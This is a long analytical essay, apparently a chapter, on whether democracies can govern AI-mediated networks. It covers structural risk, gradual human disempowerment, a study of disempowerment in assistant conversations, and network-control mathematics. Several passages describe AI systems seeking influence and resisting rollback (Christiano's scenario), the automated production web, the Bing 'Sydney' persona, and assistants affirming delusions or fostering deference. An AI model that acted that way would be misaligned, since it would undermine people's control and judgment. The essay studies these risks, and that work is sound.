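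Prewitt thinks that calling any network democratic is a category mistake. He argues that democracy governs only particular points of authority within a network, such as a government that takes direction from voters, and those points then influence the rest. People mistake networks for democracies because networks weaken dictators, but networks weaken elected governments in the same way. Suppose a country lets foreign investors build factories, and its citizens then vote for stricter rules on working conditions. The citizens still have their vote, but it achieves less because the investors may take their money abroad, so voters have to consider what investors will tolerate as well as what they themselves think is right.

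His other example is the trade in personal data. Anyone can pass on a friend's details without the friend's approval, and the friend can do the same to them. Power over data is about as decentralised as it could be, and no one in this arrangement is accountable through a vote.

The history of the internet partly supports both Komaitis and Prewitt. Komaitis acknowledges that a few companies captured the open network and that their ranking systems helped to amplify outrage and polarisation. He argues that resistance still remained possible because the companies did not own the underlying protocols, so whistleblowers could publish and people could build alternatives. This is a real benefit, but it mostly protects people from power, while Prewitt is asking how they could use power together.

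Komaitis also argues that AI reverses the internet's design by returning control to the centre, because the most capable systems depend on huge private datasets and specialised computing. He puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero". That figure is hard to take seriously, because he also describes open models that people can inspect and run themselves, though he regards them as exceptions. But if he is right about centralisation, the fear of an ownerless AI network is largely misplaced, and O'Sullivan's corporate elite better describes who holds power. Komaitis doesn't mention that centralisation could also help a state govern AI. Prewitt notes that a state could in theory radically restructure the big platforms, and centralisation at least gives it an owner to start with.

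Power is also dispersed differently in a constitution than in a network of formats and agents. A constitution names each authority, limits it and sets out how the others can check it, so a citizen can usually find out whether to petition a court or parliament. No one has assigned such roles to the letting agents, insurers and software firms that rely on the tenant's record. The freedom to leave does not help her much either, since the agents cannot realistically leave and she never joined. Prewitt's remedy for the data trade is to create new authorities that answer to the people concerned, such as organisations that bargain over data on their members' behalf. For tenants, the equivalent might be a union with seats on the committee that writes the format.

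## Scenarios in which humans lose influence without a takeover

Arendt thought that rule by Nobody would decay once enough people stopped supporting it, and she made an exception only for a ruler with an army of robots. Several AI researchers have in effect widened her exception. If software can do the work of clerks and engineers as well as soldiers, and can earn the money that governments tax, then governments may no longer need people's support, even if no AI system seizes power.

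### Risks that survive a change of actor

Until 2019, discussions of AI risk mostly concerned misuse and malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this left out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings so that even careful people do harm. One of their examples is the First World War. On a well-known interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables meant that an army had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

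One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine that a single party had behaved differently. The danger falls if the problem was a malicious user or a careless engineer, but stays about the same if the problem was structural. In a structural case, it is more useful to ask which conditions made the harm likely than which event triggered it. This is an early form of the leverage claim, but a limited one, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe think people can change those conditions by acting together. Within a country, legislatures and courts do this through regulation and liability, and the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Between countries, no authority stands above the competitors, but governments have managed agreements such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

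A structural cause is poor evidence for the responsibility claim, because structural pressure does not remove blame. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone it had detected in time to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The pressure explains the decision, but particular people still made it, and under Thompson's tests the pressure would be a partial excuse at most. In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that the word "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame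 Boeing.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes this kind of risk in a story with a slow part and a fast part. In the slow part, machine learning makes society far better at reaching goals it can measure, and the goals it can't measure fall behind. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety, so a powerful system rewarded for lowering the count may learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. In the fast part, training also produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come from one malicious system that surprises its makers.

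In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not reverse the slow part of his scenario. By then, he said, they would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves and would have nothing else to rely on. The system could stop them, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, would not want the changes rolled back. By that stage, his scenario differs from a takeover mainly in how long it took.

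Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, shifted the focus from the systems to the process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. The process that led to the tenant's refusal in the letting example is a small example. If the screening firm closed, a rival would compute a similar score, and if the clerk resigned, her successor would read it out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk, treats one version of it as essentially Critch's idea.

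Critch's main example is the production web, which he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised in a 2023 paper. In this scenario, companies automate their management to act faster. They then prefer to deal with other automated companies, because those deals close faster. Eventually the companies supply one another and need no human workers or customers, so they have no business reason to protect people. People can see this happening, but they cannot agree on when to slow it down or by how much.

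### What keeps institutions responsive now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought, which keeps them responsive to people even when nobody is trying to steer them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

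The economy depends on people to work and to spend what they earn. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by supplying it and because she earns enough to pay for it. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and people have less money with which to influence what businesses produce. Firms that insist on human approval for each decision lose customers to firms that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, so machines replace them sooner.

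Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting people and eventually without any human believers. The evidence for this is limited but interesting. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered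 the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from unrelated companies.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to educate people and extend political rights to them. Even a dictator's police can refuse an order. The paper compares a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Automated surveillance and policing would also let a government predict protests and break them up early. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

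The comparison with oil is suggestive but incomplete, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also do little paid work, yet politicians seek their votes. A defender of the comparison could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. Still, political rights seem able to outlast the dependence that helped produce them, though nobody knows for how long.

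### Why one institution may fail to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between institutions carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. If the economy stops serving people, voters can elect a government that regulates it, but companies can also influence voters and governments. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gain from replacing people with AI would have a similar motive to influence politics, and growing profits to spend on it.

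Remedies that protect people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens lose bargaining power because they now rely on the state for money and no longer fund it. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more say over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help limit its control over them, but it would also expose the state to whatever is manipulating the voters.

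This is the strongest part of the paper, because it explains how a society could respond sensibly to each problem and its people could still lose influence. It shows that the remedies have drawbacks, but not that these outweigh the benefits. For example, a guaranteed income would give a government much less leverage if courts protected it and the government could not withdraw it from critics than if officials could hand it out as they pleased.

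The claim that the loss of influence would be permanent is weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three steps, in which people hand over important decisions, then lose any meaningful say in them, then lose every realistic way of getting it back. It points out that each step needs its own evidence and that delegation alone proves little, since people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents its best evidence for the pressure to delegate. Its argument that people would have no way to regain their say relies heavily on automated security forces that could put down a revolt. If human rulers still command those forces, the result is a dictatorship, which is a form of concentrated power rather than power that nobody holds. If nobody commands them, the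 scenario is close to a takeover, which it was meant not to require.

### What stopping one company would achieve

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks to humanity's survival. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically one in which a very capable AI system seizes control. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her "perfect storm" scenario, in which manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society's resilience, until some further event sets off an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues instead fear a society that may keep running efficiently long after it has stopped serving people.

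Stopping a dangerous system in time prevents the catastrophe if the risk is decisive, but if the risk is accumulative, it removes only one of several sources of strain. Any reduction in strain still leaves society better able to absorb the next shock, so many modest interventions could each do some good.

Competition makes gradual disempowerment harder to interrupt. For example, suppose ten haulage firms each carry a tenth of a country's freight, and all let AI systems choose suppliers and set prices without human approval, which cuts their costs by 15 per cent. If a court ordered one firm to put people back in charge, its prices would rise, its customers would move to the other nine, and people would soon supervise hardly more of the freight than before. This outcome depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

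| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Other firms can replace the one that stops | All ten rely on the same model or chips, and the supplier has no rival |
| Handing over control brings an advantage | The AI's mistakes cost more than supervision does, or customers will pay extra for human approval |
| Nobody can bind all the competitors at once | A law covers every firm that carries freight in the country |
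| Firms cannot easily go back | Managers have kept their skills, and contracts allow a change of system |

If the supplier has no rival, it is a chokepoint, and the court should have addressed its order to it. A national legislature can often bind all ten firms, so the argument is strongest between countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies will be those whose citizens have the least influence. They also expect companies to work harder to evade a rule the more it costs them. For both reasons, they regard limits on AI's role as temporary measures, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

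People might instead keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that use AI. The paper cites Beren Millidge's counterargument that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports only a modest conclusion, because the aristocrats lost much of their influence over generations and to other people, and many of them remained comfortable.

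### Evidence from conversations with an AI assistant

These scenarios are mostly reasoning about the future. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the largest body of data on whether people already give up their judgment to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

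They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who has a satellite map is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Because someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when an assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, and the potential for distorted action is severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of her life.

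One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer still, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100. They appeared to have acted against their own values in about one in 5,600, for example by sending a partner a message that the assistant had written and then regretting it. The researchers estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations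 a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, the most common use.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, especially after May 2025. They could not say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the worry that markets reward products that encourage people to defer, because a company that trains its assistant on approval could teach it to take over decisions. But when the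 researchers tested the kind of model companies use to score answers during training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers.

The study cannot show whether institutions have become less responsive to people. A worker who loses her job to AI has lost economic influence, but she is not situationally disempowered if she understands why it happened. Someone can also wrongly believe that her neighbours are spying on her while living in a flourishing democracy. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between situational disempowerment and the loss of human influence. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the human members have stopped using their own judgment, economically important work could drift away from human values. Testing this would require following organisations over time, but the study looked at single conversations with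 one company's product. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes more suitable measures, such as AI's share of national output, its share of major corporate decisions, and its role in drafting laws.

### The missing resistance

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, uses only reinforcing feedback, in which a change strengthens itself, and omits balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that limits it. The societies they describe therefore slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technology has often led to organised revolt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

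Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in strikes over AI, hunger strikes outside laboratories and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and the people it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy would each alter how AI spreads. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social order that is caused by the expectation of transformative AI and could delay or even prevent its arrival.

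Jedlička is right that the scenarios include little about conflict, but he goes too far in saying that they include only reinforcing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate against it, and they consider regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms. They argue that such reactions lose force as institutions need people less. Some of Jedlička's own examples fit that claim. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when studios still needed them to write scripts. The direct effects of machine-breaking, another of his examples, were often short-lived, as he says. He also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

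A simple model illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose AI does a share *x* of society's important work. People's motive to resist is proportional to *x*, and their means to resist, which come from being needed, are proportional to 1 − *x*. If the strength of resistance is the product of the two, *x*(1 − *x*), it is 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, rises to 0.25 at one half, and falls back to 0.09 at nine tenths. On these invented assumptions, Jedlička is right about the middle of the transition and Kulveit and colleagues are right about the end. The outcome would depend on whether people win lasting protections while they still have the means to resist. Jedlička could fairly reply that votes, courts and weapons do not lose their force in step with employment, and that people who see the danger coming may resist when *x* is still small.

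The two sides also mean different things by losing influence. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do, and act, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and systems they rely on must also pursue compatible goals. If any of this fails, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Control also always belongs to particular people at a particular level, so Jedlička's loyalists might keep it after his displaced workers had lost it.

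Jedlička's examples of protests mostly show that people can still set goals, while Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will continue to achieve them. The definition also creates a problem for the gradual scenario, because humanity has never jointly set goals for the world economy and so may have had little control at that level to lose. The coffee drinker instead stands to lose the advantage of living in an economy that needs her, which could disappear without anyone overruling her decisions.

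The dispute can therefore be tested in part by observation. If a movement wins a law that puts people back in charge of certain decisions, and firms then hand those decisions back, Jedlička's balancing feedback is at work. If the law passes but the firms' AI systems go on deciding much as before, with a human signature added at the end, people can still set goals but can no longer reach them.

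## What network mathematics says about stopping or steering a network

Whether a law changes what a group of firms does depends partly on how the firms are connected. Mathematicians describe a network as a set of nodes, such as businesses or computers, joined by links, such as contracts or cables. They treat stopping a network and steering it as separate problems. Stopping a network means removing nodes until the rest can no longer reach one another, while steering it means leaving the nodes in place and pushing them towards a chosen result. The leverage claim, that no single act changes the outcome for long, covers both problems, but a network can be easy to stop and very hard to steer.

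### Random failures and missing hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on stopping a network, a simulation of two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were random, so most nodes had roughly four. In the other, new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few very large hubs. The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest route between two nodes.

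In the network with hubs, routes stayed as short as before when 5 per cent of the nodes failed at random. Nearly all the nodes in such a network have few connections, so a random failure almost always hits a node that few routes pass through. When the researchers instead removed the most connected 5 per cent, routes doubled in length. In the network without hubs, it made little difference which nodes were removed.

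Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each an independently run network. The network broke apart after they removed about 3 per cent of the nodes, starting with the largest. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* puts the Internet's breaking point at 16 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on the map and the method. The textbook gives 4 per cent for a network of emails but 76 per cent for a network of scientific citations, which has so many links that it holds together without its hubs. A network with hubs therefore does not necessarily have a weak spot.

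### The threshold for random removal

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), worked out how many nodes must fail at random before a network falls apart. An informal version of the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. Well-connected nodes have more link ends, so this method finds them more often. The node it reaches has on average *K* links, where *K* is the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number of links.
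2. One of these is the link just followed, which leaves *K* − 1 ways onward.
3. If a share *f* of all nodes has failed at random, each way onward leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *f*. On average, (1 − *f*)(*K* − 1) usable ways remain.
4. When that number is above one, routes keep branching and a large connected cluster survives. When it is below one, they die out. The threshold is where it equals one, so *f* = 1 − 1/(*K* − 1).

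In a large random network with a mean of 4 links per node, the mean of the squared number of links is the square of the mean plus the mean, or 16 + 4 = 20. So *K* = 20/4 = 5 and *f* = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which means three quarters of the nodes would have to fail.

Suppose that another network also has a mean of 4 links, but 98 per cent of its nodes have 2 links each and the other 2 per cent, the hubs, have 102. The mean of the squares is 212, so *K* is 53 and *f* is about 0.98. Random failures would hardly ever destroy this network, but removing the hubs would, because slightly over half of all link ends belong to them. Once the hubs are gone, a route that reaches a small node can continue only along that node's other link, which leads to a surviving node less than half the time, so the route soon ends.

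If the removal is less thorough and a tenth of the hubs survive, about a fifth of the small nodes remain joined in a single cluster, using the same invented numbers. Cutting off the other four fifths might be a success for a regulator trying to reduce fraud, but it would be a failure for one trying to stop a dangerous model from circulating. Cohen, Erez and colleagues observed in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that removing hubs also makes a network less useful before it falls apart.

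The formula assumes that nodes are linked at random, except that some have more links than others, but businesses do not form links at random. Two screening firms that look independent may rent the same data centre, so closing it would stop both. A firm with few links may also be the only connection between two groups. Ranking firms by their number of links would miss these cases.

For a government, a more serious limitation is that in these models removed nodes stay removed and the survivors form no new links, which in effect treats every hub as a chokepoint. If it closes an AI laboratory whose customers can move to a rival within a week, the network will soon grow back. The leverage claim is about lasting change, but the mathematics can only show which closures would hurt most at first, not how long the damage would last.

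Customers can also pay to prepare for losing a hub. *Network Science* gives the example of a hub with six spokes, where linking the outer nodes to one another protects them against the loss of the hub but doubles the number of links. A letting agent would similarly have to maintain a contract with a second screening firm that she hardly uses. Many businesses presumably won't pay for that until they expect trouble, so a government would have more leverage the first time it acts than the second.

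The textbook also points out that removing one hub rarely breaks a network, because the other hubs hold it together. Closing two large American airports for a few hours would disrupt travel across the country, but closing Atlanta, Chicago, Denver and New York together would bring North American air travel to a halt. An order against one company is like closing one airport, whereas a single law that covers every company of the same kind can act on all the hubs at once.

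A small event can also have a large effect on a network without giving anyone control over it. In August 2003, a software bug in an Ohio control room hid an overloaded power line from the operators. The failure spread from plant to plant until about 55 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

### The dispute over how common hubs are

Much of the excitement about the Notre Dame experiment came from a belief that most real networks are scale-free. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to *k*^−*α*, a pattern called a power law. If *α* is 2, nodes with ten times as many links are a hundredth as common, so very large hubs are rare but do occur.

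Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the belief that connections in real networks commonly follow a power law, using 928 network datasets from biology, technology, transport and other fields. Only 4 per cent showed the strongest kind of evidence for a power law, and 49 per cent showed no evidence at all. A log-normal distribution, which can also include very well-connected nodes, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of cases.

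Others disputed the result. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that a network's limited size can make a power law hard to see, and that many networks pass a test that allows for this. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks that much of the controversy would disappear if people adjusted their terminology. *Activity constraints and the emergence of non-scale-free networks* (2026) describes researchers still contesting the categories that Broido and Clauset used.

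Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a regulator, because anyone with a list of links can calculate *K* or simulate removing the largest nodes, whatever curve fits the list best. But Broido and Clauset also found that an exponential distribution, which leaves little room for very large hubs, fitted better than a power law in 41 per cent of the data sets and worse in 33 per cent. So a regulator can't assume that a network has dominant hubs just because it is large and grew without a plan, and would have to measure whether the AI industry has them.

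### Why a hub may be unable to steer

Steering a network requires more than keeping its nodes connected. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) uses a definition from engineering, in which a system is controllable if suitable signals can move it from any state to any other in finite time. This is an extreme requirement for a network of businesses. If each business has one price, the controller must be able to set any combination of prices.

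A driver node is a node that needs its own independent signal from outside the network. The smallest number of drivers depends on the largest matching, which is the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. A node is matched if one of these links points to it. Each unmatched node needs its own signal, so the number of drivers is the number of nodes minus the number of links in the largest matching. If every node is matched, the network still needs one driver.

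A hub that points to 100 other nodes forms a network of 101 nodes. Every link starts at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them, and the network needs 101 − 1 = 100 drivers. It needs this many because the hub passes on the same signal to every other node, so it can raise all the prices together but cannot raise one and lower another. In a chain of 101 nodes, each pointing to the next, no two of the 100 links share a start or an end, so the matching contains them all and one driver is enough.

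| Network of 101 nodes | After removing the best-placed node | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hub pointing to 100 others | 100 isolated nodes | 100 |
| Chain | Two pieces of 50 nodes | 1 |
| Ring (a chain whose last node points to the first) | One piece of 100 nodes | 1 |

By this measure, the hub network is the easiest of the three to stop and by far the hardest to steer. The ring is the reverse. A government that finds a hub therefore cannot necessarily use it to steer the network.

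Liu and colleagues counted the drivers in several dozen real networks. Steering a network of ownership links among 7,253 American corporations would require separate signals at 82 per cent of its nodes, while a network within a manufacturing company, with 77 nodes and 2,228 links, would need only one driver. In general, sparse networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of links need the most drivers, and the drivers tend not to be the hubs.

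The figure for corporations is the share of companies a controller would have to instruct separately in order to put every company in any state she liked. Few legislators would need to know this, so the figure supports the leverage claim less strongly than it seems to. A parent company that wants all its subsidiaries to stop using a software product can just tell them all to stop.

### Nodes that change by themselves

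The count is also doubtful for a technical reason. Liu and colleagues assumed that a node stays as it is unless another node changes it, except where the data include a link from the node to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues replied in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (2012) that real nodes seldom behave like this. For example, a nerve cell that receives no signal returns to its resting level. Mathematically, this tendency acts like a link from each node to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers every node, so the number of drivers falls to one, whatever the network looks like.

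Suppose that the effect of an instruction fades at a different speed for each of the hub's 100 followers. The hub still sends them all the same signal, but older instructions have more influence on the followers for which the effect fades slowly. In principle, a perfectly timed series of instructions could then bring each follower to a different chosen price.

Nobody could run an economy this way. Cowan and colleagues call the single-driver result neither reasonable nor practical for real networks, and use it to show that counting drivers is a poor test of control. The signals might have to be impossibly strong, and the system might not stay in the chosen state after reaching it. To hold outcomes at chosen levels, a controller needs at least as many independent signals as outcomes. With one signal, the hub could hold the average price steady, but not 100 separate prices.

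This limit is much more useful for judging laws, because it depends on how many outcomes the lawmakers care about. A legislature might want to keep the share of wrongly refused tenants below some level without caring which screening firm is cheapest. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Target control of complex networks*, showed that the usual method for full control overestimates how many drivers a controller needs for a chosen set of nodes. They also considered control of the whole network typically unnecessary and unfeasible. Gao, Wang and Lai (2016), in *Control efficacy of complex networks*, pointed out that outsiders can't reach every node, so a controller may have to work out how much she can control from those she can reach. For a national regulator, the unreachable nodes include many foreign companies.

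The standard model also understates what some hubs can do. It gives each node a single number, which the node passes on to all its followers. This describes a radio station fairly well, but a large platform keeps a separate file on each user and can show each one something different, so it behaves more like many driver nodes than one. Lazar's objection that a platform's chief executive can change the feed is therefore compatible with the driver-node result. Someone who can give orders to such a platform may be able to steer everyone connected to it.

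Nodes can also steer one another. The earlier letting example assumed that every agent deals with every other, so a lone agent who switched to the better record format could not bring the rest along. But if each agent deals with only a few others, one agent may make up a large share of another's partners. *Network Science* describes a network of five nodes in which each node changes once 40 per cent of its neighbours have. A change that starts at one particular node spreads to all five, but a change that starts at one of its neighbours does not spread. A public housing body that wanted to spread the better format could look for agents in positions like that first node's and pay them to switch.

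### Ashby's law and the overworked regulator

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, derived a related limit without using a network model. He called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, a regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses it has.

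Suppose screening firms have twelve ways of producing a misleading record, and a housing ministry can respond in only three ways, by issuing a fine, ordering a correction or suspending a firm. Under Ashby's condition, the ministry cannot reduce the possible outcomes below 12/3 = 4, so it cannot guarantee the one outcome it wants, an accurate record. The situation gets worse if software lets the firms invent new practices faster than the ministry can invent responses. This is probably the best mathematical argument for the worry about speed in the authority claim.

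A complicated network may still be governable under this law, because a government can change each part of the calculation. It can hire more inspectors, or give them AI systems like those Evans and colleagues imagine for public bodies. It can require one format for tenants' records, which leaves fewer ways to mislead it. It can also accept several outcomes as good enough.

Ashby's condition may also fail, which would help a legislature. If a screening firm must compensate a tenant for any false record, whatever caused it, the same response deals with all twelve practices. The firm, which knows its own software better than the ministry does, has to find out how the record went wrong, so the ministry doesn't need to. Nissenbaum's proposal of strict liability for some software would work this way, at least where victims can discover and prove the harm.

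### Meadows on where to push

Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist who modelled economies and ecosystems, offered lawmakers more practical advice in *Leverage Points* (1999). She ranked twelve kinds of place to intervene in a system. The weakest are numbers, such as tax rates and the level of a standard. The strength of feedback, the flow of information and the rules rank higher. The power to change the system's structure ranks higher still, as do the system's goals and the beliefs from which they arise.

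Her example of an information flow is a Dutch housing development where some houses had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall. The houses were otherwise alike, but families with the meter in the hall, who passed it every day, used about 30 per cent less electricity. A similar change for tenants would be a duty to send them a copy of each record when the agent receives it. This would create a new feedback loop, because the person most likely to spot a mistake currently never sees the record.

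Meadows based the ranking on experience rather than a theorem, and she called it tentative. Exceptions are easy to find. For example, a very high tax can end an activity that an unenforced new rule would not. The most powerful places on her list are also the hardest to reach, since parliaments cannot legislate what people believe. Still, she gives a good reason to doubt the leverage claim when the evidence for it is that fines have failed. Fines belong to the "numbers" category on her list, so their failure is weak evidence about what changing the rules or the flow of information would do.

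### States that use other people's hubs

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two American political scientists, connected hubs to political power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks grew unequally, with most connections running through a few hubs, whereas people had often expected these networks to make states weaker and more equal. They also argue that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

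Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, under American pressure and a European Union regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to be paid for its exports. Many of those banks regained access in 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Other sanctions were also hurting Iran, so the agreement cannot be attributed to the SWIFT disconnection alone.

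The case shows how a government can use its power to stop a network to steer it. The European Union and the United States cut off Iranian banks' access and set a condition for restoring it, so they did not need a separate signal for each bank. The hub with 100 followers becomes easier to steer if the followers badly need the hub and the person in charge can exclude them one at a time.

Farrell and Newman add two conditions that the mathematics leaves out. The state must have legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. A country whose businesses all depend on a foreign hub may have no leverage over it, even if it can see exactly where the leverage is. Using a hub for leverage also encourages others to build a replacement. Russia and China have each developed their own payment-messaging systems, although SWIFT remains far larger.

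This is poor evidence for the leverage claim, but it is only partly reassuring for supporters of democracy. Governments changed what happened in a worldwide network, but they did so through an organisation that most voters have never heard of, and ordinary Iranians, the people most affected by the decision, had no vote in it.

### The leverage claim after the mathematics

None of these results supports the leverage claim for networks in general, and a large number of nodes does not by itself make it plausible. The claim is most plausible for a network without dominant hubs, or one in which customers quickly replace whatever a regulator removes. It is also plausible when the regulator has only a few instruments but needs to hold many separate outcomes at chosen levels.

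The results are easy to misapply to governments because a legislature is not another node in the network. A statute is closer to a single signal sent to every node. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes the source of a signal from the nodes that receive it directly. In a network of 101 nodes with self-links, one source can be enough even in the simplest solution, but it has to be connected to all 101. Writing the statute corresponds to the one source, and enforcing it, which legislators tend to find harder, corresponds to the 101 connections.

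How much leverage they have also depends on what they want. To end tenant scoring, they would have to close every screening firm and keep replacements from appearing, including programs that agents could run on their own computers. If they wanted only a fairer format for tenants' records, one order to the trade association might be enough. If they wanted every refusal to be fair, they would need a tribunal that could hear each case, with enough staff to keep up with the software, because the facts differ from tenant to tenant and no single rule would cover them all.

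## Experiments in which groups of algorithms produce results nobody chose

If a letting agent turns down a tenant, the tenant can point to the refusal and a tribunal can examine it. It is harder to appeal against a going price or a standard term that grew out of thousands of separate deals. *Who governs the swarm?* (Andrea Baronchelli, 2026) applies to AI agents Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor and the author on whose authority he acts. Someone who authorises an agent to bargain is the author of every deal it makes within that authority, but nobody authorised the prices and terms that come to prevail across all the deals.

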